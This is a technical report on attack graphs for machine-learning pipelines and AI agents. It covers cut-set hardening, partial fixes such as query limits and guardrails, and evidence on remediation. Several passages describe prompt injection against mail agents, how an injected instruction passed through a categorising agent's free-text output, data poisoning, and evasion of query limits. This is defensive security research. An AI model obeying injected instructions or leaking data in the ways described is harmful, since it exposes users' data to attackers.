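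If two agents each fail in 20 per cent of trials and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 12 per cent of trials. If they always fail on the same texts, both fail in 20 per cent. The tester can measure this overlap by passing the same attacks to both agents and counting how often they fail together. All of AIRA's summarising stages use the same Nemotron model, which may help explain why the later stages gave no protection against direct attacks, although the study didn't try a different model at each stage. Changing the model behind the checking agent would be a simple way to test this explanation.

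### What another team needs to repeat the test

Konsta and colleagues found a general lack of reproducibility and openly available tools in research on automatic attack graphs. Ghosh and colleagues have made theirs easier to check by releasing records of 10,796 AIRA runs, including inputs, outputs and intermediate tool calls. For tests of predicted paths, a report should record at least the following:

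| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The facts, rules and graph, saved before the test began |
| System | Versions of the software and models, model settings, system prompts, tools, permissions and guardrails |
| Copy | How it differs from the real system, and what each trial resets |
| Attacker | Skills, starting access, time, tools and number of attempts allowed |
| Attack | Entry point, goal, exact inputs, and any step whose result the tester supplied by hand |
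| Trace | The time, action, affected component and result of every step |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who or what judged it, and how often people agreed |
| Results | Successes and trials for each attack, including runs that crashed or timed out |

The trace follows Damodaran and Rowe's "proof of attack", a chronological record that also lets defenders check whether their monitoring tools detected each step. Publishing the exact inputs may be dangerous until the weakness is fixed, so the organisation can keep them in a restricted file and give access to the team that repeats the test.

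## Choosing which weaknesses to fix

Once tests have confirmed some attack paths, an organisation could start by fixing the highest-scoring flaw, breaking the highest-scoring path, or making the cheapest set of changes that blocks every path. In the demonstration pipeline, these three approaches lead to different decisions. The flaw in the web server is the easiest to exploit, so an analyst who ranks single flaws would patch that server, which leaves the evasion path open. An analyst who ranks paths would start with evasion and limit how often each client can query the model, but an attacker could still use the poisoning path. Blocking both paths requires either two changes or the drastic step of closing the prediction service.

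In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) also criticises rankings of single flaws because they leave out how weaknesses combine along a path.

### The cheapest cut set

A cut set is a set of facts whose removal leaves the attacker no path to the goal. Each fact has a cost of removal, which can include both work and lost service. Islam, in *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, counts administrative effort and reduced availability. The minimum-cost cut set `X` solves this problem:

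```
minimise    the total cost of the facts in X
subject to  the rules cannot derive G from Np \ X
```

`G` is the attacker's goal, and `Np \ X` is the set of primitive facts left after the organisation removes those in `X`. `X` contains only primitive facts because an organisation can't remove a derived fact, such as the attacker's control of a server, without removing conditions that allow it. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, by Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, also looks for changes to a network's initial conditions.

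If every attack step needed only one earlier condition, standard network-flow methods would find the minimum cut quickly. AND nodes, which require several conditions at once, make the problem much harder. When many rules lead to the goal, each with its own combination of preconditions, the defender must remove at least one precondition from every rule, and the same precondition may appear in several rules. Finding the smallest set that includes something from every combination is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Any hitting set problem can be written as an attack graph with one rule per combination, so a fast method for finding the minimum cut in any attack graph would also solve every hitting set problem quickly.

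*Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of how costs change the answer. In it, an attacker looks for the lowest-cost way to disable a machine, but the mathematics is the same for a defender choosing which weaknesses to fix. The machine works if components a and b both work, or if b and c both work. Disabling b costs 5, and disabling a or c costs 2 each. The attacker's best choice is to disable a and c together, at a total cost of 4. Disabling b alone would also stop the machine, because b is in both combinations, but it costs more.

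An organisation that can't block every path might try to lengthen the shortest one, which is one of the aims Podder and colleagues define for their planner, SPEAR. Doing so can be hard even without AND nodes. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), it is NP-hard to find the fewest connections to block so that every remaining path has at least five steps.

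### Exact solvers and greedy approximations

NP-complete problems can still be manageable at the sizes that occur in practice. Homer and Ou (2009), in *SAT-Solving Approaches to Context-Aware Enterprise Network Security Management*, turn each rule node in a MulVAL graph into a logical clause. For the injection step in the pipeline, the clause would be:

`¬controlWeb ∨ ¬storeReachable ∨ ¬injectionFlaw ∨ writeData`

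One clause requires that at least one of the three conditions is false or the attacker can write to the training data. The analyst adds a clause requiring that the attacker does not reach the goal, and a solver searches for the lowest-cost way to satisfy all the clauses. Homer and Ou also assign a cost to each privilege the attacker might gain, so the solution may allow a minor intrusion if preventing it would cost more than the harm it would cause.

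In their example, blocking internet access to a company's VPN server would stop every attack, but it would also lock out staff who work remotely. The administrator can therefore mark that access as necessary, and the solver must then find another solution, such as patching two flaws further along. SPEAR similarly requires its changes to leave at least one legitimate connection in place.

Homer and Ou's solver took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for 100 simulated machines and 3.0 to 6.5 seconds for 250. Homer and Ou acknowledge that the simulated networks weren't realistic. A related solver that Barrère and colleagues ran on random AND-OR graphs took about 3 seconds for 10,000 nodes and 15 seconds for 20,000, on a 2014 laptop. Graphs with more AND and OR nodes took longer. *Distilling Critical Attack Graph Surface iteratively through Minimum-Cost SAT Solving* describes running such a solver repeatedly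 to show an administrator only the most critical paths.

Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) object in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs* that exact methods don't scale. The timings from Barrère and colleagues make this less of a concern for a system the size of the demonstration pipeline, although neither set of tests used a real organisation's graph. Albanese and colleagues also object that fixes share costs, which is a problem at any size. Patching many machines may cost almost as little as patching one, so adding up a separate cost for each fact can make a good plan look too expensive. The analyst can avoid this by having the solver choose between actions, each of which may remove several facts.

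A greedy method is a simpler alternative. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, repeatedly block the attack step that appears in the largest number of remaining combinations, until none is left. They prove a limit on how far the result can be from the best one. If no step appears in more than `d` combinations, the greedy set is at most this many times as large as the smallest:

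`1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/d`

For `d` = 100, the limit is about 5.2. This guarantee covers the number of steps and ignores their cost. In the example from Barrère and colleagues, the greedy method would choose b, at a cost of 5. If it instead divided the number of combinations by the cost, it would choose a and then c, for a total cost of 4.

Checking a proposed set of fixes is easy, whatever method produced it. Jha and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. With MulVAL, the analyst can delete the facts that the fixes would make false and run the tool again.

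### Fixing the demonstration pipeline

The evasion rule requires full query access, while the poisoning rule requires only limited access. A query limit therefore breaks the evasion path in the attack graph but leaves the poisoning path intact. Patching the web server, closing the injection flaw in the feature store, or ending automatic retraining is enough to break the poisoning path.

The evasion path has a likelihood of 0.61 and the poisoning path one of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.152. If the two are independent, the likelihood that at least one succeeds is:

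`0.61 + 0.152 − 0.61 × 0.152 = 0.669`

| Fix | Evasion path | Poisoning path | Combined likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.152 | 0.669 |
| Limit queries | Broken | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Patch the web server, close the injection flaw or end retraining | 0.61 | Broken | 0.61 |
| Limit queries and make any one of those three changes | Broken | Broken | 0 |
| Close the prediction service | Broken | Broken | 0 |

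These numbers are useful for comparing fixes but don't predict how often attacks will succeed.

Suppose adding the query limit takes five days of work, applying the patch one, fixing the injection flaw three and ending automatic retraining eight. The cut set that takes the least work and keeps the service open is the query limit plus the patch, at six days. If the analyst had assigned only five days to closing the service, the solver would have selected that instead. Answering queries is the purpose of the service, so the analyst should mark it as necessary rather than guess a number of days for closing the service.

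The three fixes for poisoning get the same score but give different protection. Patching the web server leaves another possible route, because the prediction service can also connect to the feature store. If someone later finds a flaw in that service's software, an attacker could use the injection flaw from there. Closing the injection flaw blocks both routes. Ending automatic retraining is the weakest fix, because altered records would stay in the store and could still poison the model when someone retrained it by hand. The model would also become less accurate as patterns in the data shifted.

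### When a fix works only some of the time

Deleting a fact from the graph assumes that the fix always works. That is true of removing a flawed program, but a query limit only makes an attack harder. If the attack needs 10,000 queries and each account may make 1,000 a day, an attacker needs ten days with one account or one day with ten accounts.

An extra rule can keep the evasion path in the graph:

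```
queryAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, decision, full) :-
    queryAccess(Principal, Pipeline, Model, decision, limited),
    evadesQueryLimit(Principal, Pipeline).
```

The analyst sets the likelihood of `evadesQueryLimit` to the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed under the limit. A tester can estimate this share by running the attack on an isolated copy of the system with and without the limit, using as many accounts as an attacker could plausibly open.

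| Share of evasion attacks the limit stops | Combined likelihood, limit alone | Combined likelihood, limit and patch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.152 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.281 | 0.153 |
| 50% | 0.410 | 0.305 |
| 10% | 0.617 | 0.549 |

The patch alone brings the combined likelihood down to 0.61, so a limit that stops only 10 per cent of attacks does slightly less good than the patch. In general, a perfect limit lowers the likelihood by 0.518 and the patch lowers it by 0.059. Per day of work, the limit is the better first choice if:

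`share stopped > 0.114 × (cost of limit / cost of patch)`

If the limit costs the same as the patch, it has to stop only 11 per cent of attacks to be the better first choice. If it costs five times as much, it has to stop 57 per cent. At nine times the cost, the patch would be the better first choice even if the limit stopped every attack.

The attacker may also switch to a method that needs fewer queries. Bitton and colleagues loaded only two attack techniques into the demonstration, but their full list includes evasion through a substitute model, which their experts rated among the most severe attacks. The poisoning path already assumes that the attacker has surrogate data and full knowledge of the task, and that attacks transfer between models. Loading the full list would therefore probably add a second evasion path, which the query limit would not block. If that path had a likelihood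 of 0.35, the combined likelihood after a perfect limit would be about 0.45 instead of 0.152. An analyst should load every relevant technique before choosing fixes, even if the resulting graph is too large to read.

Fixing one weakness can also make another easier to exploit. An attacker who spreads queries over ten days faces about 240 hourly versions of the model, and what they learn from one version may not hold for the next. Ending automatic retraining would block the poisoning path but give this attacker a model that doesn't change.

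Guardrails for agents need the same treatment as query limits. If a filter cuts the success rate of an injected instruction from 50 to 5 per cent, an attacker who sends 20 messages still has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts.

When every fix is partial, no combination of fixes brings the attacker's chance of success to zero, so no cut set exists. The analyst can instead look for the combination that reduces that chance the most within a budget. Ten candidate fixes give 1,024 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. Jha and colleagues describe a way to calculate how a fix changes the attacker's chance of success without needing a probability for every step.

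### Weaknesses that have no patch

A company can't patch a model's tendency to misjudge crafted inputs or follow injected instructions. Retraining on examples of an attack may make that attack less likely to succeed, so it lowers the attack's score in the graph but doesn't remove the path. Retraining on clean data replaces a poisoned model but doesn't stop the attacker from poisoning the next one.

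A data provenance check accepts training records only from sources that the pipeline can verify. The analyst has to add a precondition to the poisoning rule, such as `acceptsUnverifiedData(Pipeline)`, to represent this check. It would stop someone who inserts records through the injection flaw, unless the attacker can also forge the proof of origin. It would not stop an attacker who controls an approved source. Trying each new model on a small share of live traffic may also help. The experts judged attacks far more difficult against pipelines that do this, but they didn't test that judgment.

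For agents, Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the most effective way to reduce risk is to limit what injected instructions can achieve. In their customer-data scenario, the agent has to read customers' mail, so they still rate the likelihood of manipulation as high. The defender therefore has to stop the data from getting out by limiting mail recipients and web addresses, as described earlier.

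This conclusion depends partly on how Van hamme and colleagues rated the controls. Because their score depends on the least likely objective, a filter that reduced manipulation to low would lower the risk just as much as limits on tools. They rule this out because existing defences make injection less likely but can't eliminate it. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but limits on tools are also imperfect, and they didn't measure how often either control fails. The stronger argument for limiting tools is that an attacker can keep rewording a message, but no wording gives a database account permissions it doesn't have.

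Narrower permissions can interfere with the agent's work, as the read-only account would in the booking example. Ngo addresses a similar problem in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access, where a recommended change may remove a permission that the organisation needs. In one of his methods, the administrator reviews high-risk paths and decides which permissions can be removed, with the aim of cutting off paths to the most powerful accounts in as few steps as possible. Another applies the administrator's earlier answers to similar permissions. An organisation with hundreds of agent tools could use the same approach.

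Separating agents means keeping strangers' text away from the agent with powerful tools and having an agent without such tools read it. This works only if the reading agent is tightly limited in what it can send to the other. In the mail responder, the categorising agent passed on its own instructions because it could write free text. If the program had accepted only a label from a fixed list, the agent could not have passed them on that way, although an attacker could still have caused a wrong label.

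Requiring human approval is another partial fix. To model it, the analyst can add a precondition that the reviewer approves the harmful action, and estimate its likelihood from trials that mix harmful requests with ordinary ones. The trials should use the real approval screen and a realistic number of requests.

### Choke points

A choke point is a node that many or all attack paths pass through. Removing one can block many paths at once, but it isn't always the best fix. Query access is a choke point in the pipeline, and the company can't remove it. In the example from Barrère and colleagues, component b is a choke point, but two cheaper changes block the same paths.

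Counting the paths that a fix removes can also be misleading. Suppose all 1,048,576 paths in the earlier 20-stage example begin at one open port, and another, easy path begins elsewhere. Closing the port removes more than 99.9999 per cent of the paths, but the attacker can still take the easy one. A better measure is how likely the attacker is to reach the goal after the fix.

There is little independent evidence about how concentrated attack paths are in real organisations. In a small network that Jha and colleagues built as an illustration, the intruder needed every type of attack except one, so blocking any of the others would have been enough to stop the intruder. Ngo cites a 2025 report that about 70 per cent of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most critical accounts and resources, but that figure doesn't show whether the paths converge.

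The exercise that Sommestad and Sandström analysed comes closer, because independent teams carried out the attacks. One patch, applied widely, would have closed the Windows flaw behind 24 of the 40 successful attacks. However, the attackers might have found other routes, and the network was constructed. The scanner also missed the flaw, so an analyst looking for choke points in the original graph would not have found it.

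Choke points can move, too. *Heat-ray*, by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, describes attacks in which an intruder on one machine uses the privileges of whoever is logged in there to reach others. An administrator's login can therefore open a route that disappears when the session ends. Ngo points out that many methods for choosing fixes assume that the graph doesn't change.

None of this work measures concentration in training pipelines or agent applications. An organisation can check its own graph by deleting each removable fact in turn and rerunning the tool. If each run takes three seconds, testing 1,000 facts takes 50 minutes. If deleting a fact leaves the attacker no path, that fact is a complete choke point, at least for the attacks that the rules cover.

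## Whether attack-path assessments improve remediation

An assessment can produce a good list of fixes that nobody carries out. Ngo divides the work into prioritisation, which produces a short list of weaknesses, and remediation, in which an administrator weighs security against business needs and decides what to change. Methods for finding a cheap cut set are part of prioritisation, but an organisation becomes safer only through remediation.

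The question is whether adding an attack graph to a list of weaknesses sorted by severity score would help a team fix more of the important weaknesses, fix them sooner and suffer fewer incidents. Comparing companies that own an attack-path tool with companies that don't would not answer this, because the companies with the tool probably have more money and staff.

Neither Bitton and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues measured what people fixed after seeing an attack graph. It is unclear whether anyone has compared remediation with and without attack-path assessments, either on machine-learning systems or in working organisations of any kind. The available evidence comes mainly from ordinary computer networks, and most of it is indirect.

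### Four measures of remediation

Suppose a scan finds 100 weaknesses, 10 of them important. Within 90 days the team fixes 20, including 8 of the important ones.

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share fixed | Weaknesses fixed by the deadline / all weaknesses found | 20/100 = 20% |
| Coverage | Important weaknesses fixed / all important weaknesses | 8/10 = 80% |
| Efficiency | Important weaknesses fixed / all weaknesses fixed | 8/20 = 40% |
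| Time to fix | Time from a stated starting date until a test confirms the fix | Median above 90 days, since most are still open |

*A Relevance Model for Threat-Centric Ranking of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* explains that there is a trade-off between coverage and efficiency. A team that fixed all 100 weaknesses would have full coverage but an efficiency of only 10 per cent. An attack graph could improve both measures if it helped the team choose better which weaknesses to fix, even if the number fixed stayed the same.

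Organisations differ on when to start timing remediation. SANS Institute's *Key Metrics* defines the average exposure window as the time from a vulnerability's publication to its closure. In Help Net Security's *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow* (2026), Nathan Smolenski of the security company Qualys prefers to start when an exploitable flaw first appears in the organisation's own environment. Neither date suits an agent's weakness to injected instructions, which has no publication date and has usually existed since the agent went into service. A comparison of two ranking methods is fairest if timing starts when the organisation first receives the finding, because starting when the graph is ready would leave out the weeks spent describing the system to the tool.

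The end date is just as uncertain. *Exposed and Unfixed* (Vicarius, 2026) reports that only half of the organisations surveyed required a new scan or another automated check before closing a vulnerability. Others closed it once they had opened a ticket or formally accepted the risk. Vicarius sells remediation software, so it has an interest in the result, but any study that counts closed tickets has this problem. Checking a fix to an agent means repeating the attack many times and comparing the success rate with a threshold chosen in advance.

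Time to fix also has to account for weaknesses that are still open. If a team averages only those it has closed, it can improve its average by ignoring the hardest ones. Looking only at open weaknesses can make a team seem too slow, because it leaves out those fixed quickly. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) cites data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86 to 97 per cent of these open flaws were older than 90 days. A fast team could have a similar figure. Suppose a team finds 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 on the same day and never fixes the other five. After two years it has 120 open flaws, and 105 of them (88 per cent) are more than three months old.

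### Why fewer paths in the tool's own graph prove little

Researchers often test fixes by applying them to the graph and calculating what remains. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) simulates a complete fix by setting the exploitability of the affected steps to zero. Its results mostly support the intuition that the best flaws to fix are those that give an attacker a first foothold. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) counts a set of patches as successful if it stays within budget and leaves the attacker no path with a cost below a set threshold. That paper's eight test scenarios all use the same network layout.

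These methods are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they can't show that an assessment improves remediation, because they assume that every patch is installed and works.

Errors in the graph also affect the result. A path the graph omits is missing both before and after the fixes. In the exercise that Sommestad and Sandström analysed, a defender could have removed every path to full control from MulVAL's graph, and most of the machines that the attackers took over would still have been exposed.

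A fair test needs a measure from outside the graph, such as an attack by people who haven't seen it or a record of real incidents. But old incident records can mislead when attackers respond to what defenders patch. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) concerns this problem in studies that replay past attacks to compare patching rules, which can misrank the rules as a result. For example, if a company stops its mail agent from writing to strangers, an attacker may try to send data out through a web address instead, and the old records would not include that attempt.

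### Heat-ray in one large organisation

Dunagan and colleagues came closer to a direct test in 2009 with Heat-ray, which proposes changes to stop intruders from using other people's logins. They tried it on data covering eight and a half days in March 2007 from an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The resulting graph had about 352,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges.

Heat-ray works in rounds. It proposes 900 changes, such as removing a large group's administrative rights or restricting where a powerful account may log in. The administrator marks some as acceptable and others as impractical. The program uses these answers to estimate which other changes the administrator would accept, then calculates a new set of proposals.

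To measure the effect, the researchers sampled 1,000 machines and counted those from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others:

| Changes applied to the graph | Dangerous starting machines, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |
| Remove administrative rights from 167 groups with many members and machines | 503 |
| Let each powerful account log in to only one machine | 776 |
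| Both of these simple rules | 240 |

The simple rules rank each group or account only by its own connections in the graph. Like severity scores, they treat each item separately, so the comparison is decent evidence that a graph can help an administrator choose better changes in a network like this one.

The comparison somewhat favours Heat-ray. Its ten rounds produced 9,000 proposals, while the two rules together were allowed only 6,000. The measure also comes from the same graph that Heat-ray uses to choose its changes.

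The study covers choosing changes but not making them. The researchers worked with the organisation's administrators to identify changes that wouldn't interfere with people's work, turned these into guidelines and used them to judge the proposals. They accepted 1,745 of the 9,000. The ten rounds took less than three hours, including waiting for the program, which leaves little more than a second for each proposal. The researchers point out that in practice even a trivial change takes time because someone has to check with the people it affects.

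The organisation fixed problems as the researchers identified them, but the paper doesn't report how many changes were completed, how long fixes took or the incident rate. The drop from 981 to 41 is what the organisation could have achieved by making every accepted change, provided nobody granted new rights.

### Vendor figures

Companies that sell security tools publish figures on what their customers fix, usually without a comparison group. Express Computer's *Check Point finds critical vulnerabilities doubled in 2026* (2026) reports Check Point's claim that organisations carried out 85.9 per cent of recommended actions. Only 7.8 per cent of vulnerability alerts were still rated critical or high after Check Point validated them. A short list of recommendations is easier to finish than a long one, so a high completion rate doesn't show that the list contained the right items.

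Brinqa's *context driven vulnerability prioritization* describes one organisation that cut its time to fix critical flaws by 80 per cent after it began to rank them by business context. One customer picked by the vendor can't show what a typical customer would gain. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, reports in its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) that teams with a continuing test programme are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as teams that test occasionally or only for compliance. The programme may speed up repairs, but it's just as plausible that well-run teams both test regularly and repair quickly.

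Before-and-after figures are also hard to interpret because remediation times can improve without the tool. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that mean time to remediation in data from Synack, another testing company, fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, a drop of 40 per cent, although the article also puts it at about 47 per cent. A Synack customer that bought an attack-path tool at the start of 2025 might have credited it with a similar improvement even if the tool had no effect. Companies also tend to buy such tools after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

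### Whether people understand the graphs

An attack graph can't influence a decision if the decision-makers misread it. Lallie, Debattista and Bal surveyed how attack graphs and attack trees represent the parts of an attack, and describe the diagrams as useful aids for perceiving an attack. In an experiment, an adapted attack graph was more effective than the fault tree, an older diagram from reliability engineering.

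*From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026) used a more controlled design. Software converted an attack-defence tree into an attack graph, and 36 participants answered an online questionnaire about both. The order of the two forms varied between participants, so practice should not have favoured either. *An empirical evaluation of the effectiveness of attack graphs and MITRE ATT&CK* (Pirca and Lallie, 2023) compared attack graphs with tables of attack techniques among decision-makers, who are closer to the people who would have to approve a fix.

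Research on diagrams in general has had mixed results. One comparison found diagrams and tables equally effective. In another, diagrams worked better for identifying threats, but text was slightly better for working out security requirements. That difference could matter for remediation, because choosing a fix is more like working out a requirement than identifying a threat. Analysts may do best to use the graph themselves and give the repair team a short written account of one path and the change that would block it.

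All these studies measure understanding, perception or the quality of an analysis. A person may understand an attack path but lack the authority or time to act on it.

### Ranking by known or predicted exploitation

Another way to improve a list of severity scores is to consider whether attackers use a flaw, and there is more data on this approach. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) combines CVSS, EPSS and KEV, the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In a test on 28,377 real vulnerabilities, the method cut the number that needed urgent attention from about 16,000 to 850, while still covering more than 85 per cent of the actual threats.

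A team that followed this list could cut its urgent work by about 95 per cent. But the study analysed records and did not observe actual repairs. Like EPSS, the method does not account for whether an attacker can reach the flaw on a particular network, and it leaves out weaknesses without a CVE.

Carlos Raygada's *Contextual Vulnerability Prioritization at Scale*, published by the SANS Institute in October 2026, takes an approach closer to attack graphs. It evaluates a pipeline that recalculates CVSS severity for the organisation's environment and uses AI to group related fixes. The grouping may be the more useful part for a busy team, since a single update can remove several findings. Better scores would improve remediation only if they led to completed repairs.

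Patching data suggest that even a strong reason to hurry has a limited effect on how quickly flaws are fixed. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws known to be exploited and 107 days for others. The figures are based on February 2026 data from the security-ratings company Bitsight on vulnerabilities disclosed over the previous two years.

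If organisations patched each kind of flaw at a constant rate, those medians would mean that they fixed the following shares within 90 days:

```
known to be exploited:  1 − 0.5^(90/87)  = 51%
other flaws:            1 − 0.5^(90/107) = 44%
```

The difference is only 7 percentage points, and knowing about the exploitation may not explain all of it. Exploited flaws receive more publicity, and they may affect products that are easier or harder to patch. A path through a company's own systems might be more persuasive than news of attacks elsewhere, or less persuasive because nobody has used it yet.

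The US government has since made this kind of ranking compulsory for its civilian agencies. TechTarget's *Vulnerability management needs an update for the AI era* explains that a directive from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, requires them to fix the highest-risk flaws within three days and lets them defer less urgent ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Didn't Break Vulnerability Management* lists the directive's four questions: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Researchers could usefully compare the change in agencies' repair times with the change in similar organisations that the directive does not bind. But this would measure the combined effect of a legal deadline and a better ranking, and the four questions don't require an attack graph.

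Randomised trials of vulnerability notifications use a stronger design, which can show whether a warning causes repairs. Researchers find many operators with the same flaw, choose at random whom to warn first, and later check how many in each group have fixed it. To learn whether an attack path makes the warning more effective, researchers would have to send one group a severity score and the other group the same score with a path. That would be a cheap first experiment, but only for flaws that researchers can detect from outside.

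### How often organisations fix weaknesses in AI systems

In 2025, Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reported that Cobalt's customers had fixed 21 per cent of the serious findings from penetration tests of generative AI applications. Across all types of application, they had fixed 69 per cent of serious findings and 48 per cent of findings of any severity. A year later, Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reported a fix rate of 38 per cent for high-risk findings in language-model applications, still the lowest of any type of application the company tested.

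The 2026 report used test data from more than 2,700 organisations and a survey of 450 security professionals (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*). The sample is large, but it consists of companies that paid for a test. The rise in the fix rate from 21 to 38 per cent may reflect real progress. It may also reflect a change in Cobalt's customers or in what it counts, since the first figure is for "serious" findings and the second for "high-risk" ones. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) states that two serious AI weaknesses remain open for each one fixed, but a fix rate of 38 per cent would leave about 1.6.

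Part of the gap between AI systems and other software could come from how testers rate risk. Cobalt's testers rated 32 per cent of AI findings as high risk, compared with 12 per cent of all findings. If they rate AI weaknesses more severely than developers do, developers will leave more of the "high-risk" ones open. The published percentages don't show why each finding stayed open, so they can't separate this explanation from others. Three other causes are likely, and an attack graph would help more with some than with others.

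Responsibility for repairs is often unclear. In the Vicarius survey, 38 per cent of organisations said that it depended on the situation. Help Net Security's *Companies keep getting breached by vulnerabilities they already knew about* (2026) adds that 82 per cent couldn't consistently fix a weakness within the team that found it. Agents probably make this worse, because one team may write the instructions while another runs the mailbox and a third controls the database. Employees also install agents that no team has registered. A graph can list the components on an attack path, but somebody still has to decide which team must act. Recording an owner for every component in the system description would help, and it takes much less work than building a graph.

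An attack graph could be most useful for weaknesses that have no patch, such as prompt injection. A severity list leaves the developer with an item they can't close, while a graph can show another way to block the same harm, such as limiting mail recipients.

A company that rents access to a supplier's model can't retrain it and may have to wait for the supplier's next version. An attack graph can't shorten that wait, but it can help identify changes within the company's control, such as narrower tool permissions.

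The share of findings fixed can understate remediation when a team blocks an attack path without removing the underlying weakness. For example, if a company limits who its agent can email, a tester may find that the agent still follows injected instructions and leave that finding open. The share fixed would then stay the same even though data could no longer leave by email. A study that counted only closed findings could therefore miss the main benefit of an attack graph. Studies should count a weakness as resolved if the team has either removed it or blocked every agreed form of harm it could cause, and report the two separately.

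### Whether ranking is the bottleneck

The main disagreement is over what prevents organisations from fixing important weaknesses. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the bottleneck is prioritisation. In its example, a hospital has a critical flaw in a laboratory instrument that no attacker can reach, and a moderate flaw in a patient portal that is open to the internet. A team working by severity score would start with the instrument. If such cases are common, an attack graph could prevent much wasted work. Smolenski says that under 1 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2025 posed an active risk. Qualys sells tools for finding that small share, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most flaws that look severe could wait.

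*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) argues that as AI finds flaws faster, the bottleneck may move from discovery to repair and containment. The paper presents a mathematical model, not observations of organisations, but the Vicarius survey is consistent with its argument. The survey's 300 respondents said that 58 per cent of repair work needed a person, and that the most common first response to a critical flaw was to open a ticket. Ranking flaws better would not give these teams more people or reduce the number of approvals they need.

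In the same survey, 79 per cent of organisations reported an incident in the past year that involved a vulnerability they already knew about. About half of the respondents said the vulnerability had been known for 30 to 90 days. Both sides could cite this result, because the teams may have ranked the flaw too low, in which case an attack graph might have helped, or they may have ranked it correctly but been unable to fix it in time. The published results don't distinguish between the two, but an organisation can check its own records to see where each flaw stood in the repair queue when the attacker used it. If most were already near the top, the organisation should spend its money on repairs before buying another ranking tool.

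Vicarius also looked at the 20 companies that had removed people from the repair process entirely. Each used a single platform, let frontline staff make fixes without further approval, and closed a vulnerability only after a new scan. None of these practices is a better way to rank vulnerabilities. However, Vicarius sells a platform of this kind, and because all 20 companies shared the same practices, we can't tell which one, if any, made the difference.

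Building a graph can also take time away from repairs. Suppose a team has 400 hours a quarter and each fix takes 10 hours, so it completes 40 fixes. If one in four is important, it fixes 10 important weaknesses. If the team spends 100 hours on the graph, it has time for only 30 fixes, and one in three must be important for it to fix 10 again. A graph as inaccurate as the one in Sommestad and Sandström's exercise could take up those hours and also lead the team to choose worse fixes. The graph should take less time in later quarters, because the team only has to keep its description of the system up to date.

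The case for an attack graph is strongest when the team can't patch a weakness directly, because the graph can show alternatives to patching and a severity score can't. The case is weakest when an organisation already has a long queue of important flaws it knows how to patch, because what it needs is more capacity to make repairs.

### A trial that could settle it

A randomised trial could compare the two approaches. Each organisation would enter one or more machine-learning systems, and an outside team would test all of them in the same way. The researchers would randomly assign the systems to two groups. Repair teams for the control group would get the findings sorted by severity score. Repair teams for the other group would get the same findings and scores, plus an attack graph, the main paths and a suggested set of fixes.

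It is better to randomise whole systems than single findings, because a repair team that saw the graph for half of its findings would probably use what it learned on the other half. For the same reason, all the systems that one team looks after should go into the same group.

Both groups would need the same number of staff hours, and the time spent building the graph would count toward the second group's hours. Each group should also get a report of similar length and a meeting to discuss it. Otherwise, the researchers could credit the graph with an improvement caused by their extra attention.

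An independent panel would decide which findings were important before anyone saw a ranking, because defining important findings as those on a path in the graph would guarantee a result in the graph's favor. The main outcome would be the share of important findings resolved within 90 days of the test report, as confirmed by testers who didn't know which group a system was in.

The number of findings required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the control group fixes 50 per cent and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent significance level. An approximate formula for the number in each group is:

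`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) / (p2 − p1)²`

With `p1` = 0.50 and `p2` = 0.65, this gives 167, and a slightly more exact version gives 170. Both assume that each finding is independent. Findings from one system tend to share the same fate because the same people fix them. If each system has ten important findings with a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many:

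`1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9`

That is about 320 findings in each group, from about 32 systems. More findings from the same systems would help only a little, so the researchers should recruit more systems.

A rise of 15 points may be optimistic, though. The Moody's medians suggest a difference of about 7 points between exploited and other flaws:

| Rise in the share fixed within 90 days | Findings per group if independent | Findings per group in clusters of ten |
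|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 65% | 170 | 320 |
| From 50% to 57% | 800 | 1,500 |

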